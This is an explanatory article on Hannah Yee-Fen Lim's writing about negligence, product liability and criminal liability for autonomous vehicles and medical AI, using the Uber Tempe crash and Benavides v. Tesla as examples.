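# Hannah Yee-Fen Lim on civil and criminal liability for autonomous vehicles and AI systems

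## Who Lim is and what the law asks after an accident

The law on liability for autonomous vehicles determines who pays, and whether anyone is punished, when a vehicle that can do some or all of its own driving causes harm. The same questions arise for other systems that use artificial intelligence (AI), such as software that reads medical scans. Most of the rules were developed for human drivers and human mistakes, and lawyers disagree about how far they still work when software makes the decisions. Hannah Yee-Fen Lim, a lawyer in Singapore who also has a degree in computer science, has published on the subject since 2018. Her work deals mainly with compensation, and she has written little about criminal liability for accidents.

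### Lim's training and writings

Lim completed a science degree at the University of Sydney in 1991, majoring in computer science, and a law degree there in 1993. According to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), her final-year computing project applied AI to public transport using Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer writes out facts and logical rules. The contrast between this older style of AI and software that learns from data is important in her later legal writing. Since 2011 she has been an associate professor at Nanyang Business School, part of Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore.

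In 2019 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts model commercial laws, appointed Lim to an expert group on the digital economy, and that May she spoke at its Rome workshop on what happens when AI-driven systems go wrong. She was also an external reviewer of the World Health Organization's June 2021 guidance on the ethics and governance of AI for health. Accident liability is a fairly small part of her output, and much more of it concerns copyright, data protection and digital assets.

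Her fullest treatment of the subject is a short book, Lim's *Autonomous Vehicles and the Law*, which Edward Elgar published in December 2018. It has seven chapters:

1. "Introduction" sets out the thesis that autonomous vehicles are less safe than manufacturers tend to claim, and that much legal writing about them rests on misconceptions.
2. "How autonomous vehicles function" explains the technology.
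3. "Verifiable Standards of Care" applies negligence law to real crashes, separating faults in the sensors, in the car as a whole and in the driving software.
4. "Software: Difficult to verify standards of care" deals with programming methods, training data and the problem of proving anything about either.
5. "The road less travelled for regulators" reviews American rules, the European Union's law on defective products and Germany's Road Traffic Act.
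6. "Ethical responsibilities and autonomous vehicles" tests a German government committee's ethical guidelines against the control that programmers really have.
7. "For a smoother ride …" concludes that the technology is not yet ready for full operation.

That last judgment applies to the vehicles of its time, since Lim used literature published before 26 May 2018 and crashes from 2016 to 2018. Žolnerčíková (2019), in a review also titled *Autonomous Vehicles and the Law*, thought the technical chapters were the strongest and the third chapter the most important. She was less satisfied with the choice of jurisdictions. The early chapters draw on British, American and Australian law, but the fifth turns to American, European and German rules without explanation. The book also leaves out insurance and criminal liability. Daniel Seng (2019), who also reviewed the book, wanted both covered.

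The next work is a chapter on tort law, the law of civil wrongs for which an injured person can claim compensation. It appeared in 2021 in *Law and Technology in Singapore*, a reference work for students and practitioners, and again in the 2025 second edition. Reviewing the book, Jon Truby (2026) says the chapter covers standards of care in telemedicine and autonomous vehicles, the difficulty of applying negligence tests to opaque models, and wrongs committed through internet communication.

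"Tort Law", a chapter in *Law and Technology in Singapore* (edited by Chesterman, Goh and Phang), is by Kumaralingam Amirthalingam, Gary Chan Kok Yew and Lim. Lim's CV, which calls the chapter "Torts in Technology", mistakenly lists Gary Bell instead of Chan. The contents page of the second edition (2025) credits Amirthalingam, Chan and Lim, and Singapore Management University's catalogue lists the same three for both editions. The publisher's list of contributors to the first edition (2021) includes Chan but not Bell, and NTU's summary of the chapter also names Chan instead of Bell. The authorship matters because the chapter's conclusions are the joint work of three people and go further than those of the 2018 book.

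Lim wrote the third work, "Regulatory Compliance", alone. It first appeared in 2022 in *Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook on AI law edited by the lawyer Charles Kerrigan, with a second edition in 2025. The chapter explains how machine learning differs from ordinary programming, then examines the ethical principles for AI that the European Union, the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), Australia and the United States had adopted. Lim found these principles voluntary and too vague for a developer to follow. In an interview with Research Features, published with *Developing regulatory compliance for artificial intelligence*, she said the hardest part of the work was explaining AI to lawyers and regulators who may assume they already understand it. The chapter covers liability only briefly, and J.G. Allen and Florian Gamper cover it separately in the handbook's second edition.

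Lim's record in criminal law is even thinner. Other writers wrote the criminal law chapter of *Law and Technology in Singapore*. The crime-related titles in her CV, including a 2001 monograph on internet crime and a commentary on Singapore's Cybersecurity Act, concern the misuse of computers and networks, not deaths or injuries that a machine causes.

### What an injured person has to prove

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care the law requires. In English law and systems derived from it, including Singapore's, a claim has four steps. Suppose a driver looks down at a phone, runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg.

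- **Duty.** The driver must have owed the cyclist a duty of care. Road users owe one another such a duty, so nobody is likely to argue about this step. Manufacturers owe one too. The House of Lords decided in *Donoghue v Stevenson* in 1932 that a maker of ginger beer owed a duty to the person who drank it, and a carmaker stands in much the same position towards the people its cars may injure.
- **Breach.** The driver must have fallen below the standard of care, which is the level of care a reasonable person in the same position would take. The test is objective. It makes no difference that this driver was doing their best, or was new to driving.
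- **Causation.** The cyclist must show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach. If the brakes had failed a moment earlier and the car would have hit the cyclist anyway, looking at the phone did not cause the injury. The harm must also be of a kind that a reasonable person could foresee.
- **Damage.** The cyclist must have suffered a real loss, here a broken leg and perhaps some lost wages. A near miss gives no claim, however careless the driver was.

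The cyclist bears the burden of proof at every step. In an ordinary collision that is manageable, because witnesses, skid marks and phone records will usually show what the driver did, and a judge knows from experience how a careful person drives.

Strict liability applies whether or not anyone was careless. If the owner of a car were strictly liable for injuries it caused, a cyclist hit after a tyre burst would recover damages from the owner even if the tyre was new and a mechanic had checked it that morning. The cyclist would still have to prove the injury and that the car caused it.

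Product liability rules make producers answer for harm from defective products, often without proof that the producer was careless. If a brake hose leaves the factory with a crack and later fails, the injured person has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but doesn't have to identify the worker or inspection that missed the crack. Design defects are harder to assess. American courts often ask whether the producer could reasonably have chosen a safer design, which is similar to asking whether the producer breached a duty of care.

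Criminal liability, unlike civil liability, aims to punish. The state brings the case and must prove guilt to a much higher standard than a civil claimant faces. Most serious offences also require a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness, though for some, including several about road deaths, carelessness is enough. A driver who knows that the brakes have failed, drives past a school anyway and kills a child has plainly been reckless. When a robot or AI system causes the harm, there is no such obvious place to start. In *Criminal Liability, Robotics and AI Systems* (2021), the Singapore Academy of Law's Law Reform Committee asked what part the human user played, what should follow if there was no human user, and whether regulatory penalties might be preferable to criminal ones.

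All of these rules can apply to a company as well as a driver, but in practice motor claims depend heavily on the driver. Phillip Morgan explains in *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents* that compensation in England and Wales combines negligence with compulsory insurance, and that courts set the standard for drivers so high that it can come close to strict liability. A person hurt by a human driver is therefore better off than the four steps suggest. Morgan argues that when a vehicle has no driver, the claim cannot be based on a driver's negligence.

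How much this matters depends on whether a human must supervise the vehicle. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article on how existing law copes with AI, treats accidents caused by human error in semi-autonomous vehicles as ordinary negligence cases. The problem is harder when a robotaxi has no driver. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing blame in AI systems, discusses the October 2023 accident in which a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The paper argues that a negligence inquiry loses its usual focus when there is no driver, but that the victim still has a defendant in Cruise, because it designed the driving system and product liability law can examine the designer's choices. So it is harder to prove what the company did wrong, which depends on how the vehicle works, than to find someone to sue.

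### How an autonomous vehicle works

Most autonomous vehicle designs use several kinds of sensor to detect what is around the vehicle, because each kind has weaknesses. Cameras record colour and fine detail, so they can pick up traffic lights and road signs, but darkness and glare degrade the picture. Radar measures distance and speed from the echoes of radio waves. It works well in rain and fog but gives only a rough idea of shape. Lidar measures distance by timing how long pulses of laser light take to return (a delay of 200 billionths of a second means an object is about 30 metres away). Many thousands of pulses build up a three-dimensional picture, which heavy rain, snow or fog can spoil.

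Many vehicles also carry detailed stored maps of lanes, kerbs and junctions. The software can compare the map with the sensor readings to work out where the car is and what should be ahead. But roadworks can make the map out of date overnight.

The software then combines these readings, classifies the objects around the car, predicts where they will move, chooses a path and sends commands to the steering, motor and brakes. Programmers can write parts of this as explicit rules, such as a simple rule to brake if an obstacle in the lane is closer than the stopping distance. After a crash, an expert witness can read that rule, check the calculation and give an opinion on whether a competent programmer would have written it. Lim stresses in her book that much of an autonomous vehicle is this familiar kind of software, and that some of its functions already exist in conventional cars.

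Recognising a pedestrian is different, because nobody can write rules that cover every posture, coat and angle of light. Developers use machine learning instead. In the most common version, supervised learning, they collect many pictures that people have labelled "pedestrian", "cyclist" or "lorry" and run them through a neural network, a program that classifies images using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Whenever the network's output differs from the label, the training procedure shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network classifies most new pictures correctly, but the weights contain no readable line that defines a pedestrian.

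For a court, this means first that the system's behaviour depends on the examples as well as the code. If the training pictures include very few people in wheelchairs, the network may misclassify one on the road even though the programmers made no error in the code. NTU's *The AI Rulebook Is Being Written* (2026), a summary of Lim's regulatory chapter, gives this reliance on data as the reason such systems are nearly impossible to audit. Second, when the network does go wrong, the cause may not be traceable to any particular part of it. *Law Proofing the Future* gives the example of an autonomous truck that accelerates into a traffic jam because its software has classified the stopped cars as background scenery. An investigator could establish that the misclassification happened, but finding out why would mean interpreting the network's weights. Lawyers and engineers call a system a black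 box when nobody can explain its workings well enough to do that.

### Lim's argument

Lim argues that an expert can check a car's sensors and other physical components against existing standards, so a court can decide whether the manufacturer took reasonable care. She argued in 2018 that the driving software has no such standards, so nothing settles which programming method a careful developer would choose, or how much training data is enough and of what quality. The injured person must still prove a breach, usually without seeing the code or the data, and even the developers of a learned system may be unable to explain its output. A claim can therefore fail at the second step, breach, even if the injury is serious and the car plainly caused it. Lim, Amirthalingam and Chan reach a blunter conclusion in their later chapter. According to the summary in NTU's *Who's Liable When Machines Make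 Mistakes?* (2025), traditional negligence law "simply won't work here", and victims will struggle to get any compensation without strict liability or new product liability rules.

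## Negligence: when makers, operators and doctors can be shown to be at fault

Lim was more hopeful about negligence law in her 2018 book. Žolnerčíková reports that in the chapter "Verifiable Standards of Care" Lim says who she thinks was in breach in each Tesla and Uber crash it covers. According to Seng, Lim argues that meeting the standard requires more sensors, a wider variety of them, greater use of detailed maps and more training data.

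This approach works well for sensors and maps. An expert can count the lidar units on a car, look up their range, compare them with what other makers fitted at the time and estimate what another unit would have cost. Training data is harder to assess, because Lim also holds that there is no standard for how much is enough.

Courts would probably judge a manufacturer against industry standards and the conduct of a reasonable manufacturer, according to CMS Law-Now (2020), which summarises a Singapore Academy of Law report on autonomous vehicles. It adds that these cars usually have overlapping detection and safety functions, which makes a breach harder to show. If radar reliably picks up what a weak camera misses, fitting the weak camera may not be careless. Marchant (2025) proposes that courts give partial weight to private technical standards. Under this approach, a manufacturer could cite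 compliance in its defence, and a claimant could cite non-compliance as evidence of carelessness. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives ISO 26262 and UL 4600 as examples and says that few jurors are likely to have heard of either.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel. Press reports that spring, when Lim's research for the book ended, focused on the sensors. In The Star's *Uber’s use of fewer safety sensors prompts questions after Arizona crash* (2018), former employees and industry experts said that Uber's switch from Ford to Volvo cars had left more blind spots. The Fords had seven lidar units, as Just Auto also reported, and the Volvo had one. Velodyne, which supplied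 the lidar, acknowledged a blind spot of about three metres around the car. In Insurance Journal's *Uber Cut Back on Safety Sensors on Volvo Involved in Fatal Accidents* (2018), a Velodyne executive said that avoiding pedestrians, especially at night, also requires lidar on the sides.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found a different explanation. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that the car had eight radars and eleven cameras as well as the lidar, and recorded no sensor failure. Radar detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, far beyond the blind spot, which left the software 5.6 seconds to respond.

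| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
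| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Emergency: no braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | Safety driver takes the steering wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record of someone moving steadily across the road. It predicted movement partly from the type of object, and assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

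Uber had also limited the car's braking. If avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of gravitational acceleration, the software withheld braking for one second. Uber wanted to prevent violent stops for false alarms and to give the safety driver time to take over, but the car gave no warning when that second began. If the permitted braking could still prevent the collision after the delay, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, although harder braking would have softened the impact.

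The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which shut off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber thought that the two systems' radars might interfere, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, compared with 39 mph in the real crash. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

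The safety driver was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

### Who a negligence claim could reach

The NTSB does not decide legal fault, and American law does not allow its reports to be used in damages suits. A claimant would therefore have to prove the same facts from the car's data, company records and witnesses.

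On those facts, the easiest claim is against the safety driver, whom Arizona later prosecuted. Uber prohibited phone use at the wheel and Arizona law prohibits watching video while driving, so the breach is clear. The NTSB's estimate for an attentive driver establishes causation. An employer is normally liable for an employee's negligence at work, so Uber would probably have to pay even if a court found no fault in its own decisions.

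Those decisions are open to criticism too. Uber had cameras facing its safety drivers but seldom reviewed the recordings. When it did so between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, so it had reason to expect distraction. Yet about five months before the crash, it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. A judge does not need to know how a neural network works to decide whether a reasonable company would have done this. Some lapses would not support a claim, however. Uber applied its drug-testing policy only sporadically, but the NTSB ruled out impairment of the driver, so better testing would not have prevented the crash.

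A claim about the software is harder but could succeed. People at Uber chose to delay emergency braking and to discard an object's history whenever its label changed. An expert can examine those choices more easily than the learned classifications that kept changing. Uber trained its safety drivers to expect pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, so it could hardly argue that the situation was unforeseeable. Later changes suggest that precautions were available. In Uber's simulation, software from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time. Changing the radar frequency also allowed Volvo's braking system to stay on. American courts generally do not accept later improvements as proof of earlier carelessness, but they may admit evidence of them if the defendant denies that a precaution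 was feasible.

Uber could reply that any test system makes mistakes, that unnecessary hard braking is dangerous and that the safety driver was there to handle this situation. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay in braking might be technically reasonable, but criticised Uber for removing other protections at the same time.

Claims against the suppliers look weak. Investigators found no relevant mechanical defect in the Volvo, and Velodyne's lidar had detected Herzberg. However, Volvo helped Uber arrange for the factory braking system to switch off, and a claimant could question that. In many legal systems, Herzberg's own conduct would reduce the damages, since she crossed in front of an approaching car and had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood.

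The Tempe case therefore supports Lim's view that courts can judge parts of an autonomous vehicle, but her division between physical components and software fits the case poorly. Several of the most questionable decisions concerned software, and they are easier to assess than whether one lidar was enough.

### Seng's objections

Seng doubts that more equipment necessarily makes a car better. Extra devices bring noise, or unexplained variation in the readings, which can degrade the useful data and make it harder to combine. He imagines a second lidar that detects something unclassifiable in the distance while the main lidar and the map show a clear road. The car could continue, slow down, stop or ask a human to take over, but braking for nothing can cause a collision from behind, and a sudden handover can confuse the driver. The Tempe case gives this objection some support. Uber delayed braking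 because it feared false alarms, and possible radar interference was one reason for switching off Volvo's system.

Lim could answer that good engineering can make use of even a poor additional sensor, although she has not published this reply. Suppose one sensor measures distance with a typical error of 10 centimetres and another with 20. If the errors are independent, weighting each reading by the inverse of its squared error reduces the combined error to about 9 centimetres. She could also point out that Uber and Volvo eventually solved the interference problem.

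The calculation assumes that the developer knows how large the errors are, and averaging distances does not establish whether an object is there. A court would need to know how the software would have used a missing sensor's readings before it could decide whether the sensor would have prevented a crash. Seng's objection is therefore strongest against a general rule that careful manufacturers fit more sensors of every kind. It is weaker where a claimant can show that a specific missing sensor would have made a difference.

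He also thinks the book says too little about developers and their subcontractors, as distinct from manufacturers. Developers integrate the sensors, maps, drivetrain and safety systems. In Tempe, the developer was Uber, while Volvo built the car. Lim could answer that the same negligence test applies to whichever firm made the careless choice. That would be right in principle, but the claimant still has to find out which firm made it. When Volvo's braking system is shut off to accommodate Uber's software, the claimant may need records from both companies to establish who proposed this and who knew the risks.

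### What accident statistics can and cannot show

In 2018 Lim concluded that neither statistics nor science had shown that autonomous vehicles would be safer than existing traffic. That conclusion is now out of date for at least one company. By June 2026 Waymo's cars, which combine lidar, radar and cameras, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 95% lower than that of human drivers.

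Waymo produced these figures itself. It corrected the human injury rate for unreported crashes, weighted it towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and left freeways out of the comparison. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. However, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion independently in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

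No comparable figure is available for Tesla, which relies on cameras. According to IIHS, Waymo is the only company that volunteers its driverless mileage, and without mileage nobody can calculate a crash rate. When Tesla presented a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals in October 2024, Lim criticised the lack of radar and lidar in Reuters' *Lot of sci-fi smoke and mirrors* (2024). She did not think the car could sense its surroundings properly, and said that without this "no AI algorithm is going to help you drive that car safely". Her criticism is consistent with her book, but it is an opinion about engineering and does not address liability. KC Boyce, an analyst quoted in the same article, also saw the camera-only design as a handicap, and thought Tesla's large store of driving video might offset it but was sceptical that it would be enough.

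A court could not determine which sensors reasonable care requires from safety figures alone, even excellent ones. Waymo's cars differ from human drivers in far more than their sensors. They use detailed maps and cannot be drunk or distracted by a phone. Isolating the effect of lidar would require comparing cars with and without it, running similar software on similar roads. A negligence claim also concerns one crash, so a low overall rate would not excuse omitting a cheap precaution that might have prevented it. Waymo's rate implies roughly 180 injury crashes over those miles, regardless of fault, and such a precaution might have prevented some of them.

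Human ability can also be too low a standard. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, point out that the Uber car's lidar could detect objects further away in the dark than a person could. They thought a human driver would have hit Herzberg too, which conflicts with the NTSB's finding about an attentive driver. Even if they were right, a developer could still be careless in failing to use a warning from the car's sensors.

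### Doctors, hospitals and medical software

In medicine, a professional usually stands between the software and the patient. Lysaght, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making in Healthcare*, examine clinical decision support systems, which analyse patient data and suggest a diagnosis or treatment. They place legal and moral responsibility for the decision on the doctor. They compare such a system to an X-ray machine, arguing that a doctor need not understand its engineering but must know its limits and how well it performs.

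This means a doctor can be at fault for rejecting good advice. Suppose the software flags a disease from symptoms in the patient's record, but the doctor dismisses the warning and misses the diagnosis. Lysaght and colleagues expect a court to examine whether the doctor neglected information that a doctor could reasonably be expected to know. The patient would also have to show that the mistake deprived them of the chance of a better outcome. The legal standard depends on the stage of care. In *Hii Chii Kok v Ooi Peng Jin London Lucien* (2017), Singapore's Court of Appeal separated diagnosis, advice and treatment, and set a different standard for advice, which later legislation has changed.

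A doctor who accepts bad advice is in a different position. *Doctors’ perception on the ethical use of AI-enabled clinical decision support systems* (Huang, Lim and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews about such a case with 30 doctors at Tan Tock Seng Hospital in Singapore, held between October 2022 and January 2023. Half were specialists, and 20 had no prior knowledge of these systems. In the scenario, software trained on data from a Singapore hospital's patients recommends an antibiotic for a tourist from South India. The patient has resistant bacteria that are common in India but rare in Singapore. The interviewers asked whether the doctor should be liable if the patient gets worse.

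Fourteen of the 30 recognised the problem with the training data only after the interviewer asked where the data came from, and another six did not address it. Huang and colleagues conclude that the legal position of doctors, hospitals and software suppliers is unclear. Thirty interviews at one hospital cannot show how commonly doctors overlook training data, but they cast doubt on the X-ray comparison. If many competent doctors would not think to ask about the data, a court may hesitate to call one of them careless. The NTSB's evidence on automation also suggests a related risk that people monitor a system less closely when it seldom fails.

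The patient might then claim against the hospital or the developer. Lysaght and colleagues distinguish developers, who make and maintain the software, from "implementers", who use it to provide care, and note that one organisation can be both. Lim's medical work thus makes a distinction that Seng found underdeveloped in her book. In the antibiotic case, this distinction suggests asking whether the hospital checked that the software suited foreign patients and trained its staff in the software's limits, and whether the developer disclosed whose data it had used. Under ordinary negligence principles, more than one party could be liable for the same injury. NTU's summary of the joint tort chapter leaves open whether the doctor, hospital or developer would be liable.

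The same summary raises the possibility that doctors could be negligent for not using AI if it becomes the accepted standard. Courts could reach that result without a new rule, because they judge doctors largely by competent professional practice. Better results in a few studies would probably not be enough to establish negligence. A claimant would have a stronger case if most comparable hospitals used the system, the doctor's hospital could have obtained it, and it would probably have detected the disease in time.

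Experiments suggest how people judge doctors who receive AI advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia and colleagues (2021) surveyed 2,000 American adults, who assigned less liability to doctors who gave standard care and to doctors who accepted the software's recommendation. A 2026 experiment, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, reproduced this pattern and also found it among German physicians. When the software recommended unusual treatment, participants judged doctors who accepted it and doctors who rejected it about equally. A doctor therefore seems most exposed to liability after rejecting AI advice that agreed with standard care. Neither experiment settles what should happen to a doctor who never consulted the software, and in Singapore judges, not juries, decide negligence claims.

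## Opaque software and the case for strict liability

Uber's one-second braking delay in Tempe was a rule people had chosen, so an expert could find and criticise it. Lim's fourth chapter deals mainly with software that is harder to check in this way.

Much of the chapter's reasoning reappears in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) that reports the discussions of a working group of lawyers that included Lim. The paper cites pages 83 to 95 of Lim's book for a fuller account. AI agents are programs that plan and carry out tasks for a user, but the points about proof apply equally to cars.

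Even when people wrote the rules, checking the code takes specialist skill and money, and the developer may refuse to hand over code it regards as a trade secret. For a learned component, an expert must also examine the training data, with little to measure it against. Nobody can state how many examples are enough, because that depends on the task. It is just as hard to say how varied they must be to represent real conditions, or to check that people labelled them all correctly. Some members of the group concluded that it is a near "impossibility" for a claimant to pinpoint what went wrong. Amirthalingam, Chan and Lim rely on the same obstacles in their joint chapter, according to NTU's summary.

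A court can order a developer to disclose secret information about its software, but disclosure hardly helps a claimant if there is no standard to judge the software by. Ten million training images, for example, are of little use if no witness can say how many a careful developer would have used. Standards have developed somewhat since Lim wrote. Singapore published TR 68, a provisional national standard for autonomous vehicles, in January 2019 and added guidelines on machine learning in 2021, according to the Singapore chapter of Chambers' legal guide *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), written by the law firm Drew & Napier. A claimant could cite a departure from those guidelines as evidence of carelessness.

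An expert might also test a network without explaining it. Suppose the expert shows the software 1,000 pictures of people using crutches and it misses 80 of them, while a competitor's software misses two. That would be evidence that the developer had tested too little, even if nobody could say which weights were responsible, so "impossible" is too strong a word. The claimant would still need access to the version of the software that was running on the day of the crash, and enough money for the expert. For a person with modest injuries, that cost may rule out a claim.

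### The limits of existing product liability

Product liability seems to avoid this problem because the claimant need not prove that anyone was careless. Lim discusses it in her fifth chapter, which Seng describes as covering the scope and limitations of strict liability for defects. The older law has three weaknesses when applied to self-driving cars.

It is not always clear whether software is a product. The EU's 1985 directive on defective products applied to movable goods and electricity but did not mention software. A claimant can usually avoid the question by suing over the whole car, but it matters if the claimant wants to sue a separate developer, or if a faulty update arrived years after the sale. *Product Liability Law and AI* (2024) argues more broadly that these rules assume physical objects moving along an orderly chain from producer to buyer. For the United States, the legal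 scholar Michael Rustad proposes extending product liability to defective software components in autonomous vehicles, so that everyone in the chain of distribution could be liable.

It is also unclear what counts as a defect. An inspector can identify a cracked brake hose as defective because it differs from the manufacturer's design, but a neural network that misreads one scene in a million is working as its developer trained it. Under the EU test, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court would have to decide whether that means the safety of a good human driver, of the best competing software, or something higher. According to Chambers, the Singapore Academy of Law's 2020 report on autonomous cars concluded that product liability presents the same difficulties as negligence, because the claimant must still prove that the software was defective.

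The 1985 directive allows a producer to escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product went on the market. A developer could try to use this defence for a failure that no test had revealed.

Žolnerčíková found Lim's treatment of European law incomplete even for 2018. Its discussion of product defects cites robotics guidelines from 2014 but omits a 2017 European Parliament report on civil law rules for robots and an April 2018 European Commission paper on liability for new digital technologies.

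According to Seng, Lim's book ends with a call for regulators to intervene actively. In their later chapter, Amirthalingam, Chan and Lim suggest that regulators may have to make manufacturers strictly liable or write new product liability rules. They warn, in NTU's summary, that public trust in autonomous vehicles could collapse if victims struggle to get compensation. The two options could differ a good deal in practice. New product liability rules might still require a defect but make it easier to prove. Under the purest form of strict liability, the manufacturer would pay whenever its car caused an injury, even if the car had no defect.

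### A claimant who won: Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida case shows what a claimant can win under existing law. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed but requires the driver to watch the road. McGee bent down to pick up a phone, and the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible in August 2025 and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

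The claimants won on product liability. They argued that the car's design was defective and that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. Their lawyers criticised Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and for doing too little to check that drivers were paying attention. Tesla blamed McGee, who had kept a foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. A jury could assess these arguments without knowing why a neural network had classified an object in a particular way.

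The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it could not find a detailed electronic record of the crash, and that a specialist working for the claimants then recovered the record from the car's computer. It showed what the system had detected before the impact. Tesla denied hiding it deliberately. The claimants would have had a much weaker case without an expert who could extract the data, and they still waited more than six years for a verdict.

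Disputes over company records also involve hardware. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that a Florida family accuses Tesla of repeatedly refusing to hand over records of underbody impact tests and wants the court to end the case in the family's favour. Crash data can also help the manufacturer. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that federal investigators found that a driver whose car killed a woman in her Texas home had fully pressed the accelerator.

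Benavides therefore disproves the broad claim that victims cannot prove their case, but it is weaker evidence against the narrower claim about negligence, because the jury decided the case under product liability. The car also had a human supervisor. A person hit by a driverless robotaxi could not argue that the company had failed to keep the driver attentive, but could still make the argument about unsuitable roads.

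Tesla has appealed the verdict. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking the federal appeals court to overturn it, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which they say Florida law requires. That limit would cut the $200 million in punitive damages to about $129 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation. If the court counts the full loss, before the jury divided it between Tesla and McGee, the limit would be about $390 million and the $200 million would stand.

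### One accident under four sets of rules

An invented case makes the alternatives easier to compare. At dusk, a man carrying a large mirror walks onto a pedestrian crossing. The software of an approaching driverless taxi mistakes the reflected street for open road, so the taxi hits him without slowing down and breaks his hip. One company built the car, another trained the software and a third runs the taxi service. The car's data recorder shows that the software was driving and never detected a person. Under each alternative, the man must prove his injury and the losses it caused.

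| Rules | What else the man must prove | Who finally pays |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A particular company was careless, and this caused the injury | That company or its insurer; the man himself if he cannot prove it |
| Strict product liability | The car or its software was defective, and the defect caused the injury | The producer or its insurer; the man himself if he cannot prove it |
| Fault or defect, with disclosure and presumptions | Enough to make the claim plausible, then facts that allow the court to presume the rest | The company responsible, unless it disproves the presumption |
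| Insurer pays first | The car was driving itself and caused the accident | The motor insurer, unless it recovers the money from the company responsible |

If the man sues in negligence, his chances depend on what he finds in the companies' files. If testers had warned the developer about reflections and the developer ignored them, he has a good case. If nobody had thought of mirrors, he must argue that a careful developer would have, and the developer will answer that no collection of pictures can include everything people carry across a road.

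Strict product liability makes the developer's foresight less important. The man can argue that anyone is entitled to expect a taxi to stop for a person on a crossing. The producer might reply that no driving system is perfect and that this one injures fewer people than human drivers do, or that nobody could have discovered the fault earlier. If manufacturers were strictly liable even without a defect, the data recorder's evidence would practically settle the case.

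The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, takes the third row's approach to defects. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Access Partnership's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* (2026) notes that the directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Once the man presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the company complies but the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, the man only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can then try to prove the opposite.

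These rules deal with most of Lim's obstacles. Disclosure reduces secrecy, and the presumption helps where nobody can explain the network. The missing standard for training data also matters less, because the test is how safe the product should have been. The directive keeps the defence for undiscoverable defects, although member states may remove it. A manufacturer generally cannot avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if the defect came from an update under its control. The man could still lose, because he needs an expert to show that a defect is likely, and the company knows much more about the software than he does.

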